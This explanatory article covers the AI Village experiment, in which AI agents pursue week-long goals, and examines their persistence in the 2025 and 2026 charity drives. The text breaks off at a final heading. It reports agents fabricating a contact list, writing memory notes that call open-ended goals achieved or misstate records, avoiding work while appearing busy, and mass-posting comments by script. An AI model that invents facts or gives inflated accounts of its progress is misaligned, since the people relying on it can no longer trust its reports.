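# Multi-week experiments with AI agents pursuing real-world goals, and what they show about strategic persistence

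## What the experiments are and what strategic persistence means

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents built on models from several companies work for days or weeks towards goals such as raising money for charity or holding an event in a park. Each agent has its own computer, and they all share a group chat. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run the experiment every weekday since 1 April 2025. It is the best documented of a small number of similar experiments, some of which have agents run a shop or place them in a simulated town. All of these experiments bear on strategic persistence, which means keeping the same goal over a long period while changing methods when they fail.

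### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a program that takes in text, and now also images, and produces text. If someone asks it to book a hall, it will only write a paragraph about booking one.

An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *How the AI Village works* (Adam Binksmith, June 2026) describes the steps. The model receives a prompt that describes its situation and replies in a fixed format that picks one tool from a menu, such as typing text, clicking at given coordinates or sending a message to the group. A server carries out the instruction on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and includes it in a new prompt. The loop repeats for as long as the server is running.

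The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt, tools, memory and schedule. A Village prompt contains basic instructions from the staff, the agent's notes to itself, and the latest chat messages and actions. The model retains nothing between prompts, so a goal can carry over from one day to the next only through text that the scaffold feeds back in.

This makes it hard to credit or blame a model for what an agent does. Binksmith's example is Pokémon. Some developers have written scaffolds just for that game, with tools that keep the model from having to rely on its poor vision, and models play much better with them. But then it is hard to tell how much of the game the programmer has solved rather than the model. AI Digest uses a general scaffold for that reason. To check that this scaffold was not limiting the agents, the staff ran a second copy of Anthropic's Claude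 Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and noticed no major difference between the two over four months. This was an informal observation of one model, but it makes it less likely that a clumsy scaffold explains most of Opus 4.5's mistakes.

### Short contests and open-ended goals

Many tests of how AI systems plan and bargain are short contests, such as a chess game between two models or ten rounds of offers over how to split a sum of money. They last minutes or hours. The rules fix which moves are legal, the end is known in advance or easy to recognise, and there is a score. Each game starts afresh, so a model's mistakes don't carry over to the next one.

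The goal "Raise as much money for charity as you can" comes with no list of moves, and the attempt ends only when the organiser has scheduled it to end. The effects of a bad week, such as a suspended account or a donor who has stopped answering, carry over into the next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress and former OpenAI researcher who had much of the original idea for the Village, calls it "kinda an anti-benchmark" in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025). He means that nobody has broken the problem into pieces beforehand. The agents must reduce an unbounded goal to a project they can carry out. In his view, most of their failures in the first months came at this step, because they made plans without realising the limits of their abilities. The agents may also recruit people to help, which few benchmarks allow.

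Agents also have difficulty judging when they are finished. Christine Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and points out in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026), an essay for the magazine Asterisk, that an agent with an open-ended goal often has no score to check. It has to make up its own signs of being finished, and it often picks the wrong ones. Some agents keep producing documents long after the documents have stopped helping, while others declare success and stop early.

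The two kinds of test overlap somewhat, since the Village has also hosted chess tournaments and weeks of competitive gaming, with scores. Length seems to matter even there. According to Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* (2026), during a contest to play as many online games as possible, OpenAI's GPT-5 stopped playing and started making spreadsheets to track which agents were winning. It got little further than formatting the header rows. An agent has many opportunities to leave its task this way during a week with a computer and an internet connection, but none in a single game of chess, where it can only move a piece.

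### The four parts of strategic persistence

Nobody can look inside an agent and read off its determination. But anyone with its logs can check four things:

- the goal stays the same;
- the agent's actions serve that goal;
- the agent drops means that have failed;
- after a setback, the agent resumes.

Separating the goal from the actions matters in the Village because the scaffold puts a reminder of the current goal into the standing instructions that the agent sees at every step. An agent can therefore state its goal perfectly on any day of the month without having done anything about it, so its actions are much better evidence of persistence than its statements.

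Suppose an agent has three weeks to fill a room with 40 people for a free lecture. It builds a sign-up page and clicks "Publish", but nothing happens. Over the next three days, it clicks four hundred times. The agent is still trying to fill the room and returns to the job every morning, but its commitment to one method is keeping it from doing so. An agent with strategic persistence would check whether its clicks were missing the button, then try the keyboard. If that failed too, it would move to another sign-up service or collect names by email.

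Suppose instead that the agent gives up on the button and spends the three days on a colour-coded seating plan. It has now dropped the goal along with the method that failed. This is goal displacement, which means replacing the assigned goal with an easier activity that resembles work on it. GPT-5's spreadsheets are a real example.

Web pages sometimes hang and recover, so a second click is sensible and a fifth may be. Any fixed limit on clicks would be arbitrary. A more useful test is whether anything changed between attempts, either in what the agent knew or in how it tried. Four hundred identical clicks fail this test, but five attempts based on different guesses about the fault would pass.

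The definition leaves out success, since an agent may do everything right and raise nothing because strangers rarely answer emails from machines, while another may find a generous donor on its first morning. It also leaves out the influence of other agents and truthful reporting, both of which can determine whether an agent persists in a shared experiment. Other agents may help it out of a dead end or lead it into one. And if an agent wrongly notes on Tuesday that the sign-up page is live, it will have no reason to go back and finish it on Wednesday.

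### From a plan for 100 agents to 27

In August 2024, Kokotajlo pitched Sage the idea of giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming it all. AI Digest started smaller. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Village* (Binksmith, 2025), describes four agents with one group chat and a single shared goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. Two of them ran on Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other two on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. AI Digest at first called the project the Agent Village. In the early months, anyone watching could write to the agents in the chat.

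The team was unimpressive. The staff did not know why GPT-4o kept using its "pause" function, first for seconds, then for a minute, and then for 12 hours as soon as the day's session began.

Since then the project has added more agents and run them for longer each day. Shoshannah Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (February 2026) gives the figures for the first nine months. The last column of the table multiplies agents by hours to give a rough idea of how much there is to watch.

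| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agents × hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Tekofsky |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 21 | Tekofsky |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | 40–50 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | over 60 | Binksmith |
| Later in 2026 | 27 | 8 | 216 | Kozobarich |

The agents' working day went from four hours to eight after the middle of June 2026. Binksmith's FAQ from that month gives their hours as 10am to 2pm Pacific time, and a later edition on the AI Village newsletter's site gives them as 9am to 5pm. Kokotajlo had hoped for an eight-hour day much sooner. He gave the project $100,000 in 2025 with that in mind, and guessed that AI safety funders should be spending something like $4 million a year on it. As of June 2026, computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month. In late summer AI Digest was running 27 agents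 in the main Village and another 11 in a side Village open to humans.

The growth complicates any comparison between early and late results. The staff add new models as companies release them, and agents in 2026 also differ from those in 2025 in how many colleagues they have, how long they work, and whether strangers can talk to them. Tekofsky reports that agents from late 2025 did far better at long goals than those from that spring. Better models are the obvious explanation, but other conditions changed too.

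### What the agents have to do

The staff set a goal by posting a message in the chat. Binksmith describes most goals as collaborative, like organising an event. In some weeks each agent works on its own version of the same thing, such as a personal website, and in others the agents compete. The staff also regularly let the agents choose their own goals.

The agents' goals vary widely. AI Digest's public timeline for 2025 includes writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person, running rival merchandise stores, designing an experiment on human subjects, giving each other therapy, and creating a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. Another goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Some of these goals test persistence better than others. An agent running a T-shirt shop can check its profit on any afternoon and see whether a change of plan has helped. It can't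 check its effect on global poverty this way, so it could do almost anything for a week and describe it as progress.

A goal's length can be measured in calendar days or in run hours, the hours the agents are switched on. Run hours are the fairer measure of how much work an agent could have done. The event with the story took 33 days but only 48 run hours. By June 2026 the usual goal lasted a week, which meant 20 run hours, or 40 on the eight-hour schedule. At 40 hours, a one-week goal now gives an agent nearly as much working time as the 33-day event did in spring 2025, with far fewer overnight breaks. The newer runs therefore test long stretches of work more than the older ones did, and test resuming work after a break less.

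### What AI Digest wants to learn

AI Digest built the Village to fill a gap it sees in standard benchmarks. Tekofsky says that benchmarks measure narrow abilities under controlled conditions, such as whether a model can solve a coding problem. They do not show what an agent will do when it is stuck or its instructions are vague, or whether it will invent information. Binksmith told Hindustan Times that he also wants to know what models "choose to do in open-ended settings". *AI Village*, the team's 2026 description of its research stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives the aim as learning "what agents do when left to their own devices".

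The project is also meant for the public. AI Digest chose to run one continuous Village rather than repeat the same goal many times, partly because a single story is easier for non-experts to follow. It has since opened the records to researchers, and its *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying them.

One reader of Kokotajlo's pitch objected that a good test of what agents can do gives AI companies something to train against. Kokotajlo agreed that speeding up those companies was the main way the project could do harm. He thought it was worth the risk because much of his hope depends on the public learning what AI systems can do while there is still time to act.

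Keeping a single Village limits what scientists can learn from it. Tekofsky calls its events "existence proofs". They show that something can happen, but not how often it would happen if the staff started again with fresh agents. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site, which seems about right.

The discoveries that Kokotajlo imagined in 2025 included two opposing ones. Large teams of agents might help each other recover from errors, and so keep going for longer than expected from tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete. Or agents might become more erratic the longer they run. A one-hour contest can provide little evidence about either possibility. The Village has now been running for eighteen months, with a single copy of nearly every model. AI Digest has tried a few of the goals again in separate experiments, but the long run has happened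 only once, and it is unclear how much it can show about persistence that short contests cannot.

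## How a goal is carried from one day to the next

An agent in the Village learns what it is supposed to be doing by reading about it before every action. The staff wrote part of the text, but most of what the agent believes about its progress comes from its own earlier notes.

The agent Gemini 3.1 Pro is easy to follow through a day because AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* shows part of its memory file and a log of its latest computer sessions. On Thursday 5 November 2026, the agent had 63 followers on delve.town, an online community, and its goal was to get as many as it could.

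### A working day

The agents start at 9am Pacific time, when the server puts together their first prompts. Each prompt includes a reminder of the goal, which since July 2026 has had two parts: a goal for the whole Village, followed by a personal one for the agent. The agent's memory file, made up of its notes to itself, comes next, followed by the recent chat and actions.

Even with that reminder of the goal's wording in front of it, Gemini could still lose track of what the goal meant. The goal was to get as many followers as possible, which has no end point. Yet its memory file repeated the goal correctly and then described it as "successfully achieved, secured, and held against structural decay".

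An agent has to open a session and write a short goal for it before doing anything on its computer. In writing that goal, the agent turns a large goal into a few minutes' work, and it can choose the wrong work even while the assigned goal remains unchanged in its prompt. Gemini's session goals that Thursday included "Terminal standby" and "Final goal standby". The staff had asked it two days earlier to stop posting on Twitter and contacting people, which left it with less to do, but it still had two days to look for followers on delve.town.

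Within a session, the agent clicks, types or runs commands. Gemini had averaged 169 actions an hour since joining in March. An agent may misread a screenshot, mistake a failed click for a successful one and carry the error forward. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which describes the project's released records, advises researchers to treat an agent's account of events as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

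Agents also post to the chat, and each message goes into the prompts of the other agents in the room. This helps them share work, but it also spreads mistakes. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) recounts that, during the preparations, one agent invented a contact list and all the others recorded it in their memories.

An agent can also stop working for a while. Until October 2026, it had a pause tool and chose how long to pause. Gemini once set the wrong length and paused for 24 hours.

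### Memory consolidation

The record of recent events grows with every action and would eventually fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. So every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to consolidate its memory by condensing what it has been doing into a shorter text to read later.

According to Binksmith, the agent normally writes a note of what to keep from the current session, and the scaffold adds it to the end of the memory file. The agent then starts afresh with the updated file. When the file gets too long, the agent must rewrite all of it. The staff encourage it to keep as much as it can and don't allow extremely short rewrites, so it can't erase most of its memory at once.

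At Gemini's average pace, 40 actions take about 14 minutes, so an eight-hour day would contain more than 30 consolidations. The night is a much longer break, but an agent already has to pick up its work from notes about four times an hour during the day.

When an agent adds a note, it can lose only information from the past quarter of an hour or so, but when it rewrites the whole file, it can lose or change anything in it, including facts from months ago. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a given note, the note has a 36% chance of still being there after twenty rewrites. The chance is presumably higher for notes the agent uses every day and lower for ones it hasn't needed for a month. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

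Kozobarich points to a loss that is harder to notice, where summaries keep a conclusion but drop the doubts about it. An agent may first note that a form seemed to work when it last looked. A few summaries later, the note has become "the form works," and the agent has no reason to test it. While the original record is still in the prompt, an agent can often catch such a mistake by checking what it did, but after consolidation it may have only the conclusion.

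Consolidation also takes time, and the agent doesn't respond until it finishes. This rarely matters on an ordinary day, but it did at a live event in San Francisco in June 2026. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that the human host cued Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to welcome the guests while it was consolidating, and it took 69 seconds to reply.

### What survives the night

The server stops at the end of the day. The next morning, the agent still has the goal text, its memory file, the files on its computer, its Google and GitHub accounts, and the chat history. The agent should lose nothing overnight, because the scaffold builds every prompt from stored text even during the day. But the outside world changes while the server is off, so by morning people may have answered emails or a website may have suspended an account.

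Some of the information that survives from one day to the next is much easier for the agent to use than the rest. The goal text and the memory file go into the prompt automatically. Files on the computer don't, so an agent whose memory no longer mentions a spreadsheet of donors can't make use of it unless another agent brings it up.

The prompt includes only recent chat messages. To find out about older ones, the agent asks a search tool a question about a range of dates, and another AI reads the chat from that period and writes an answer. This works only if the agent realises it has forgotten something. Kozobarich observed that the agents keep exhaustive records and then fail to go back to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, however, searched the chat history too often. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how it did so repeatedly during that year's charity drive to monitor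 the Village, and compares this to refreshing a mailbox to avoid new tasks.

The memory file also carries over when the goal changes, and old habits can persist with it. When the staff announce a new goal, they often suggest that the agents write down that the old one is finished, but this doesn't guarantee a clean start. The agents spent the week before the 2026 charity drive talking to AI agents outside the Village, then aimed most of their fundraising appeals at AI agents too.

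### How "avoid these threads" became a warning

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took part in that drive, noticed that the Village's agents were having circular conversations with one another on social media sites for AI agents, so it listed the threads in its memory as ones to avoid. The note was sensible and served the goal of raising money. But after Gemini consolidated its memory, the reason in the new version for avoiding the threads was to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". The staff worked out what had happened by looking at the memory file from before the consolidation.

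The instruction stayed the same, but the reason for it changed completely. At first this would make no difference, since Gemini would stay out of the same threads either way, but it could matter later. If Gemini avoids a thread because the thread wastes time, it can return when a potential donor turns up there, but if it believes the thread threatens its sanity, it should stay away whatever happens, and perhaps avoid similar threads as well.

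The model, as well as the compression, may have contributed to the strange wording. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky reported that Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro was already describing its days in the Village as a "simulation" that December. A different model might have shortened the same note without adding drama.

Gemini's memory file from November 2026 contains a similar change. Tekofsky had told Gemini that its Twitter messages were becoming repetitive and that it might be distressed, and had offered it a week off from posting and outreach. The file listed the Twitter campaign as "TERMINATED" and its methods as "permanently suspended". It also quoted her request to refrain "during this time", so Gemini could still have discovered that the break was temporary, though the next rewrite of the file might drop the quotation.

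Both examples come from one agent, so they don't show how often consolidation changes a note's meaning. AI Digest's dataset contains about 165,000 saved memories, so researchers could trace many more notes the same way.

### Changes to the set-up

The routine was different in 2025 and has kept changing. AI Digest supplies a dated log of scaffold changes with its dataset, and warns researchers to read the log before drawing conclusions about how behaviour has changed over time.

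The largest early change was closing the chat to the public. Binksmith says that viewers could write to the agents from April to August 2025, while Tekofsky puts the closure halfway through a contest between merchandise stores, which ended in mid-July. Before then, viewers sometimes reminded agents of their goals and sometimes distracted them. They taught the agents to paste web addresses instead of typing them from memory, but they also got OpenAI's o1 to play Wordle on the first day of a charity drive, according to AI Digest. The agents' progress in those months was partly due to help from viewers. People can still reach the agents by email, and staff still send them messages. For the June 2026 event, AI Digest also had an experienced organiser, Larissa Schiavo, work with the agents in the chat.

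The agents also changed, sometimes in the middle of a goal. Within 23 days of the start of the 2025 charity drive, AI Digest had replaced three of the four original agents with newer models. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed throughout, and the new agents had to learn the job from scratch.

By 2026 AI Digest seldom retired agents, but it kept adding them, so the teams still changed. According to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), two more agents joined near the end of that year's drive. Partway through, the staff also introduced a tool that agents had to use to request approval before contacting strangers. In June, Claude Fable 5 joined the event team on the second day and did much of the preparation, but it missed the event because Anthropic suspended access to the model under a US export control directive.

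In late 2025 the Village got its first text-only agent, DeepSeek-V3.2. It can't see screenshots, so it works by running commands and sometimes asks other agents to click on things for it. Some other agents lost days of work to misclicks, which DeepSeek-V3.2 avoids, but it can't use some websites without help. Comparing it with an agent that uses a mouse therefore partly means comparing their tools.

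AI Digest also began dividing the agents between chat rooms. It usually puts the most capable model from each leading company, plus the best open-source one, in a room called #best, and the others in #rest. For the 2026 charity drive, the staff had only the agents in #best raise money, to make the team more like the four agents of 2025. In July 2026 they moved all the agents into a single room, where each could again be distracted by all the others.

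The scaffold also sends automatic nudges, messages that tell an idle agent to get back to work. Kozobarich traces the need for them to agents such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. In AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026), the system nudged DeepSeek six times in four days for writing gameplay "protocols" instead of playing any games.

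The nudges were sometimes wrong because the system couldn't always distinguish an idle agent from one that had a reason to wait. They misfired more than 40 times in August 2026, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026), and the staff turned them off. In October the staff also removed the tool that agents had used to pause themselves. Both the nudges and the tool's removal make persistence harder to study, since an agent that returned to work in June may have been responding to a nudge, and agents from October onward had no pause tool.

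The longer working days began partway through the record: three-hour days on 18 July 2025, four-hour days on 22 October 2025, and eight-hour days on 29 June 2026. The staff announced the eight-hour day in the opening message of AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026).

### Calendar days and run hours

AI Digest gives the length of each goal in "agent hours", which measure how long the run lasted, not the combined hours of all the agents. For example, the assistant contest ran eight hours a day for five days with more than a dozen agents, and AI Digest lists it as 40 agent hours.

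The table compares AI Digest's figures for the charity drives and events with the hours the normal weekday schedule would have produced. The calendar days include both the first and the last, so the 2025 event comes to 34 days rather than the 33 AI Digest gives.

| Goal | Dates | Calendar days | Weekdays × scheduled hours | Run hours listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity drive, 2025 | 2 April–9 May | 38 | 28 × 2 = 56 | 66 |
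| Story and event, 2025 | 16 May–18 June | 34 | 24 × 2 = 48 | 48 |
| Charity drive, 2026 | 2–24 April | 23 | 17 × 4 = 68 | 93 |
| Event, 2026 | 8–13 June | 6 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 36 |

Only the 2025 event matches exactly. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* gives 30 days of about two hours each for the first charity drive, or 60 hours in total, which falls between the other two figures. The 2026 event was on a Saturday evening, outside the normal schedule, and at least one agent seems to have worked well past the usual 2pm finish earlier that week. Work outside the normal schedule would account for much of the difference.

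It is unclear whether the 2026 charity drive ran for 93 hours or 68. Four hours on every calendar day would come to 92, so the agents may have worked through the weekends. But Tekofsky says the staff aimed for a similar number of hours to the 2025 drive, and 68 is much closer to that than 93.

Even with the higher figure, these projects were short compared with a human job. The 2025 charity drive lasted more than five weeks, but the agents ran for only about 7% of that time, less than two 40-hour weeks. The 2026 event lasted only six days, but its 36 hours were three-quarters of what the 2025 event had received in almost five weeks.

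Even a goal that takes few run hours can put a lot of strain on an agent's memory. At Gemini's average pace, an agent would consolidate its memory roughly 300 to 400 times during the 2026 charity drive, depending on which figure for the drive's hours is right.

One goal lasted far longer than the four in the table. On 6 July 2026 AI Digest gave each agent a personal goal to maximise and told them they would have two to five weeks, but it let them continue until 6 November. AI Digest lists 742 run hours, which is about eight hours for each of the 90 weekdays in that period and about three times the combined total for the other four goals.

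By then the Village had been running for nineteen months, but no agent had pursued one goal for that long. Some didn't even keep the same personal goal from July to November. The staff moved Claude Opus 5 from word puzzles to mathematics in late July. Gemini 3.1 Pro had started out trying to gain Twitter followers and received its delve.town goal only on 12 October. It had 20 working days, or about 160 run hours, to pursue the new goal.

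## Keeping to the goal: the charity drives of 2025 and 2026

The charity drives are the closest the Village has come to a repeated test of whether agents keep to a goal. The staff set the same goal in April 2025 and April 2026. The second team was much more capable than the first but raised only $510, compared with the first team's $1,984.

### The 2025 drive

On 2 April 2025 the staff asked the Village's four original agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. The agents searched the web, wrote Google Docs and made a comparison spreadsheet. According to AI Digest, they looked at figures from GiveWell, an organisation that estimates how much good charities do with each dollar, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements at $3,500. They chose Helen Keller International, which runs a supplement programme for children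 in sub-Saharan Africa.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a page on the donation site JustGiving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to make one at the same time but failed. Binksmith reported in the launch post that the drive had raised $300 after a week. The agents later opened a second page, for the Malaria Consortium, so that donors in the EU who couldn't give to a US-based charity could contribute. Each page had a target of $3,500, the agents' estimate of the cost of saving one life. The staff had asked them to raise as much as possible, and the agents seem to have chosen the combined $7,000 target themselves.

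Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work that could reach a donor. Tekofsky reports that it created a Twitter account and posted actively, held a public question-and-answer session, sent out a press release and wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Its most popular tweets were a parody in which mosquito executives panic about donations to malaria prevention, and it was still writing them on day 35. No other agent kept a social media campaign going, and Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with raising most of the money.

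Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept one goal for more than five weeks and tried several ways of reaching it, so it comes closest of the 2025 agents to strategic persistence. It was not efficient. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, a profile of the agent, recounts that when someone asked for a Twitter update, it would spend three computer sessions writing up plans before it posted anything. (Language models wrote AI Digest's profiles and its histories of each goal, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.)

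The other agents contributed much less. o1 handled Reddit and planned to build a reputation by commenting until it could post in the larger forums, but Reddit suspended it as a bot. Its replacement, o3, made images for the campaign. GPT-4o was mostly inactive. Its replacement, GPT-4.1, stayed active but wrote documents nobody used and started jobs it then dropped, including setting up a Twitter account, and the staff eventually asked it to go inactive again.

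On 9 May the agents published a last appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. It gave final totals of $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from 9 supporters for the Malaria Consortium. Together they made up 28.3% of the $7,000 target.

The money had come in unevenly. o1's last memory file, which AI Digest has published, gives a total of $400. It lists GPT-4.1 as a teammate, so it must date from 15 or 16 April, the only two days when both agents were taking part. By 23 April the total was about $1,700. If o1's figure was up to date, roughly $1,300 of the $1,984 arrived in about eight days, and the last 16 days of the drive brought in less than $300. It is unclear why donations came in faster that week, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tweeting before, during and after it.

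### Documents, trackers and visitors

Goal displacement was common during the drive. Tekofsky writes that the agents often spent much of their time on Google Docs, progress trackers and "insight reports" until the staff urged them to do something else. Even then, the agents often didn't know what to do next.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most trouble keeping to the goal. AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that by day 8 the agent had written strategic action plans, a donor tracking system, a social media schedule and an analysis re-evaluating the goal. Around day 13 it finished drafting a press release, then kept announcing for days that it would format it. It wrote that it was repeating itself instead of acting, and responded by opening another session to format the press release.

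On 23 April, its last day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened five computer sessions in 22 minutes. The stated purpose of four was to verify donations or the links to the donation pages. Some checking is reasonable before an agent hands over its work. But its memory still listed the combined total as $1,678, while the totals for the two pages, listed just below, add up to $1,704.

Each of these documents had some connection to fundraising, which makes goal displacement hard for an agent to catch. A campaign with hundreds of donors needs a tracking system, but the Malaria Consortium page had only three or four at the time (the memory file gives both numbers), few enough for an agent to record in one line of its notes.

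It is unclear how many documents there were. AI Digest gives two figures, neither of which looks like a careful count. Its profile credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about 73 Google Docs, while its history of the drive credits the whole team with about 47 unnecessary ones.

Viewers in the public chat also distracted the agents from fundraising. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a version of the arcade game Arkanoid for a viewer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet watched cat videos, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote maths exercises in Spanish for somebody's daughter. One visitor urgently needed a four-day itinerary for Warsaw. Another got the agents to attempt an OnlyFans page, and the staff brought in chat moderation earlier than planned. The agents sometimes refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned down requests to play Arkanoid and to write controversial tweets, and steered the conversation back to the fundraiser.

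The agents' viewers were also their donors. Messages on the Malaria Consortium donations read "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!", and Tekofsky concluded a year later that people who watched the agents' progress had been the main source of money. So although the Arkanoid game and the donor tracker both look like time lost to the goal, an hour spent making a game for a viewer may well have been better fundraising than an hour spent on the tracker. No agent seems to have reasoned that way.

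### The 2026 repeat

The second drive began on 2 April 2026, the Village's first anniversary. The staff told the agents that last year's Village had started with the same goal and asked them to "see how far you get this time". They also recommended choosing a widely known charity. The agents were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no viewers in the chat. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders, known by its French initials as MSF. Their donation page on Every.org, *AI Village Turns 1*, was created by the account claude.opus.46.model and had a target of $5,000.

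The agents first asked people for donations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) followed with comments reporting $65 from two donors on the second day and $115 from three donors by 7 April. A forum user replied that the comments might be spam because they were promotional, and that nobody had explained how MSF related to effective altruism.

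The agents then turned mostly to other AI agents. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, a post on the programming site Dev.to, gemini-3-1-pro attributed the change to a staff instruction against unsolicited outreach to humans. It wrote that a planned campaign on one site had been cancelled, that moderators had deleted a draft on another, and that the team would now concentrate on places that welcomed agents. Habits from the previous week's goal probably contributed too, since the rule closed off many human sites and the agents already knew somewhere else to go.

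One of those places was ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents. It had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments, and Claude Opus had written all but 190 of the comments. Opus must have used a script, because it would have had to post about 2,000 comments an hour even if it had commented throughout the 93 run hours that AI Digest lists for the drive.

The agents also thought a lack of trust was holding donors back. Gemini wrote on 8 April that establishing trust was an AI agent's biggest difficulty. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, posted a day later, describes how the agents published a machine-readable file with the campaign's current state and repeated its contents on several sites, so that donors who saw the same numbers in separate places would believe them. This was a more sophisticated version of the 2025 donor tracker. But in the donors' messages on Every.org, one called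 the agents "precious" and another wrote them a poem, and none mentioned verified totals.

### The $232 target

The agents also wrongly believed that the previous year's record was $232. On 8 April gemini-3-1-pro (2026) asked for a sixth donor to help "beat last year's record of $232". Two days later, in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) announced that the team had beaten it, with $235 from six people. It set a stretch goal of $250, which was $15 away, and said the campaign would end at 2pm that day.

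Gemini wrote these posts before anyone had corrected it, so they are good evidence of what it believed at the time. The real total for 2025 was more than eight times higher than the figure it was trying to beat. The staff's opening message had given no deadline, and the drive went on for two more weeks. The agents may have assumed it would end on the 10th because that was a Friday, when Village goals usually end.

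On 14 April Binksmith told the agents about the mistake. In *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, gemini-3-1-pro explained that the agents had taken the $232 from one of their own pages and that the correct total was $1,984. According to AI Digest, the agents adopted the new target at once.

The agents could have found the error themselves. AI Digest's public timeline already listed the $1,984 figure, and GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's chat history during the drive.

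It is hard to tell how much the low target hurt the fundraising. The Every.org page showed a $5,000 goal throughout, and the agents kept working after they passed $232 and then $250. But an agent that thinks it has already broken the record has less reason to question its methods, and the team did not change its methods much until the staff stepped in.

### After the correction

On 15 April Tekofsky urged the agents to do more than post links and to "apply all your creativity". Over the next nine days, the campaign site grew to 29 pages. The agents made two videos, a trivia game about MSF and a memory game about medical supplies. They also wrote guides to getting an employer to match a donation, opened a live question-and-answer page, and wrote a poem that visitors could read once the total reached $500.

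One human supporter, who used the name Minuteandone, gave the agents much of their direction. GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't create a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. Minuteandone also suggested making a game, found broken links under the videos, and complained that the site's thank-you letter generator felt like lying, since the thanks did not come from the agents. The agents fixed each problem quickly.

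AI Digest's history of the drive, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, calls this "genuine strategic adaptation". The agents did replace a failed method with others, but they did so after the staff and a supporter had told them to. The episode is therefore better evidence that they take advice well than that they can recognise a failing plan.

The new work did not bring in money any faster. The drive raised about $300 in the 12 days before the correction and $210 in the remaining 11 days. A single large gift would have reversed that comparison.

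AI Digest put the final total at $510 from 17 donors. Every.org's listing for the charity, Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), shows $505 from 16 supporters for the agents' page, a difference of one small gift. At least one donation came from contact with other agents. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and the man it worked for, who had met the Village's agents online, gave together and left a joint message. Another donor was the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Promoting a fundraiser to AIs can therefore reach human donors, though indirectly.

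### Why the total fell

The total raised fell by 74% between the two drives, although the models had improved over that year by practically any other measure. Tekofsky warns against treating the result as a comparison of the agents because so much else had changed.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 at a time, 7 in all | 4, then 6 near the end |
| Chat | Open to viewers | Agents only |
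| Contacting strangers | No approval system | Staff approval required, from partway through |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Main audience | Viewers and Twitter followers | Other AI agents |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |
| Total | $1,984 | $510 |

Tekofsky thinks the main reason for the fall is that fewer people were following along. Viewers could no longer talk to the agents, and by 2026 many people used agents at work, so a fundraiser run by AIs was less novel. The Twitter follower counts fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 gained about ten.

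The choice of charity may also have mattered. The 2025 charities were favourites of the effective altruism community, where many people follow AI closely. In 2026, the agents followed the staff's seemingly sensible advice to pick a household name, and a member of that community publicly questioned the relevance of the charity they chose. It is unclear whether this reduced donations.

Both the number of supporters and the average gift (in the table, each total divided by its number of supporters) fell from 2025 to 2026. At the 2025 average, the nine missing supporters would have given $687, and the 17 who did give would have given $787 more than they did. Smaller gifts therefore account for more than half of the shortfall. Persistence can help an agent bring more people to a donation page, but it has much less to do with whether a visitor gives $30 or $76.

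Money is a poor measure of persistence for other reasons too. The $1,984 is a total for the whole team, so it doesn't distinguish Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tweeted for five weeks, from GPT-4o, which slept for long periods. And in 2025 about two thirds of the money seems to have arrived in a little over a week in the middle of April, with no known change in how hard the agents were working, so the rise and fall in donations isn't evidence that their persistence changed.

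### What to count instead

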